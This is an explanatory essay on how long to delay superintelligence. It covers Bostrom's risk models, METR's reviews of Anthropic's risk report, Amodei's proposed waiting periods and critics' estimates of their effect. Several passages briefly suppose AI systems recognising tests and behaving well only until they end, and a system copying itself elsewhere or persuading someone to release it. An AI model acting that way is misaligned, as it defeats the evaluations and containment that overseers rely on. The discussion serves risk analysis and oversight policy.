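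Amodei is right that the risk isn't fixed, but that doesn't mean anyone yet knows how to make it very small. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

The models also leave out outcomes worse than death. Bostrom's formula assumes that life after a successful launch has positive value, so it excludes a world in which people live for centuries under a system or a dictator they can't escape. Including even a small chance of such a world would lower the acceptable risk. However, Bostrom notes that a misaligned system might not kill everyone, in which case an acceptable chance of misalignment could be higher than his figures suggest.

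### What carries over from driverless cars

The argument that people die during a delay applies to superintelligence too. Deaths from cancer during a pause matter as much as deaths caused by human drivers while a city delays its driverless fleet. Amodei (2026) mentions in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

The choice of baseline matters just as much here. Just as a city can compare its fleet with buses or better human drivers, humanity can compare superintelligence with weaker AI systems that do medical research. Bostrom accepts that medical progress without superintelligence could justify a much longer wait. He estimates that if we became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years would carry less risk of death than waiting 10 years does now.

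Other arguments for early deployment fail. RAND's case for allowing imperfect self-driving cars relied on early mistakes killing far fewer people than the cars would save later. If an early superintelligent system kills everyone, nobody is left to be saved later or to receive compensation.

Evidence from use is also much weaker. Statisticians can estimate a crash rate from Waymo's record, but nobody can launch superintelligence repeatedly to estimate how often it would cause extinction. Developers can test weaker models, but a more capable system might behave differently, or might recognize a test and behave well only until it ends.

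Starting small offers less protection with superintelligent AI than with cars, because a system that one company uses in one building might still copy itself elsewhere or persuade someone to let it out. There may be no second try, so the quasi-option value of waiting for better evidence could be enormous, but only if waiting produces evidence that could change the decision.

### What outside reviewers found at Anthropic

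Nobody has yet had to make this decision about a superintelligent system, but companies already have to judge whether their current models could cause a catastrophe. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk from misalignment in its models was low. It also acknowledged that the models might have more hidden abilities, and recognize tests more often, than it believed.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its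 methods would have detected a higher risk.

That is reassuring about the models they reviewed, but a safety argument based on a model's limited ability no longer applies once a later model overcomes those limits. The test results also give little reason to think the risk is low if they would have been the same had it been high.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

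METR had much more access for two assessments in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but concluded that the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

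Secrecy may be justified, since a report that sped up every competitor could increase the danger. But it also means the public has to rely on METR's judgment without seeing most of the evidence for it. If even other experts can't check that evidence, a majority of humanity is far from being able to give informed consent.

### A wait of 60 to 90 days

In November 2026, Amodei proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The purpose is to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which each AI system helps create a more capable successor faster than people can check the results. He still opposes a general pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. (A rival's likely behavior is a better argument for a rule that binds everyone than for a launch.)

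Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The wait could grow over time, according to the Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company has also delayed its next model by six weeks, until January, which Amodei called "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

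Critics think these delays are far too short. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They estimated that a 60-day wait after each new frontier AI model would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

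Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour. He thinks Amodei is offering to slow down to 85 when he needs to stop the car. Häggström supposes there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely powerful AI. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 12 weeks.

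A short wait could still be useful if researchers get a lot of safety work done in that time. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 20%. If it falls by 20% a year, a delay of 126 days lowers it only to about 18.5%. If researchers make the rapid progress that Bostrom hopes for and the risk falls by 90% a year, the same delay lowers it to about 9%. Anthropic's 14-day rule allows for this, since it restricts only capabilities research and lets the company use the new model for safety work. But if the company will go ahead on day 15 whatever the researchers find, even a serious warning won't prevent a disaster.

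In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States isn't that far ahead of China, so he expects such a slowdown to need China's cooperation. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind.

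Amodei has argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He and Lifland disagree largely about how quickly safety research can make progress. Lowering the risk from 20% to 1% would take about 16 months if it fell by 90% a year, but more than 13 years if it fell by 20% a year. It will be hard to tell whether Amodei or Lifland is closer to the truth while evaluators doubt that they could detect a higher risk, because a company can't tell how fast the danger is falling unless it can measure it.
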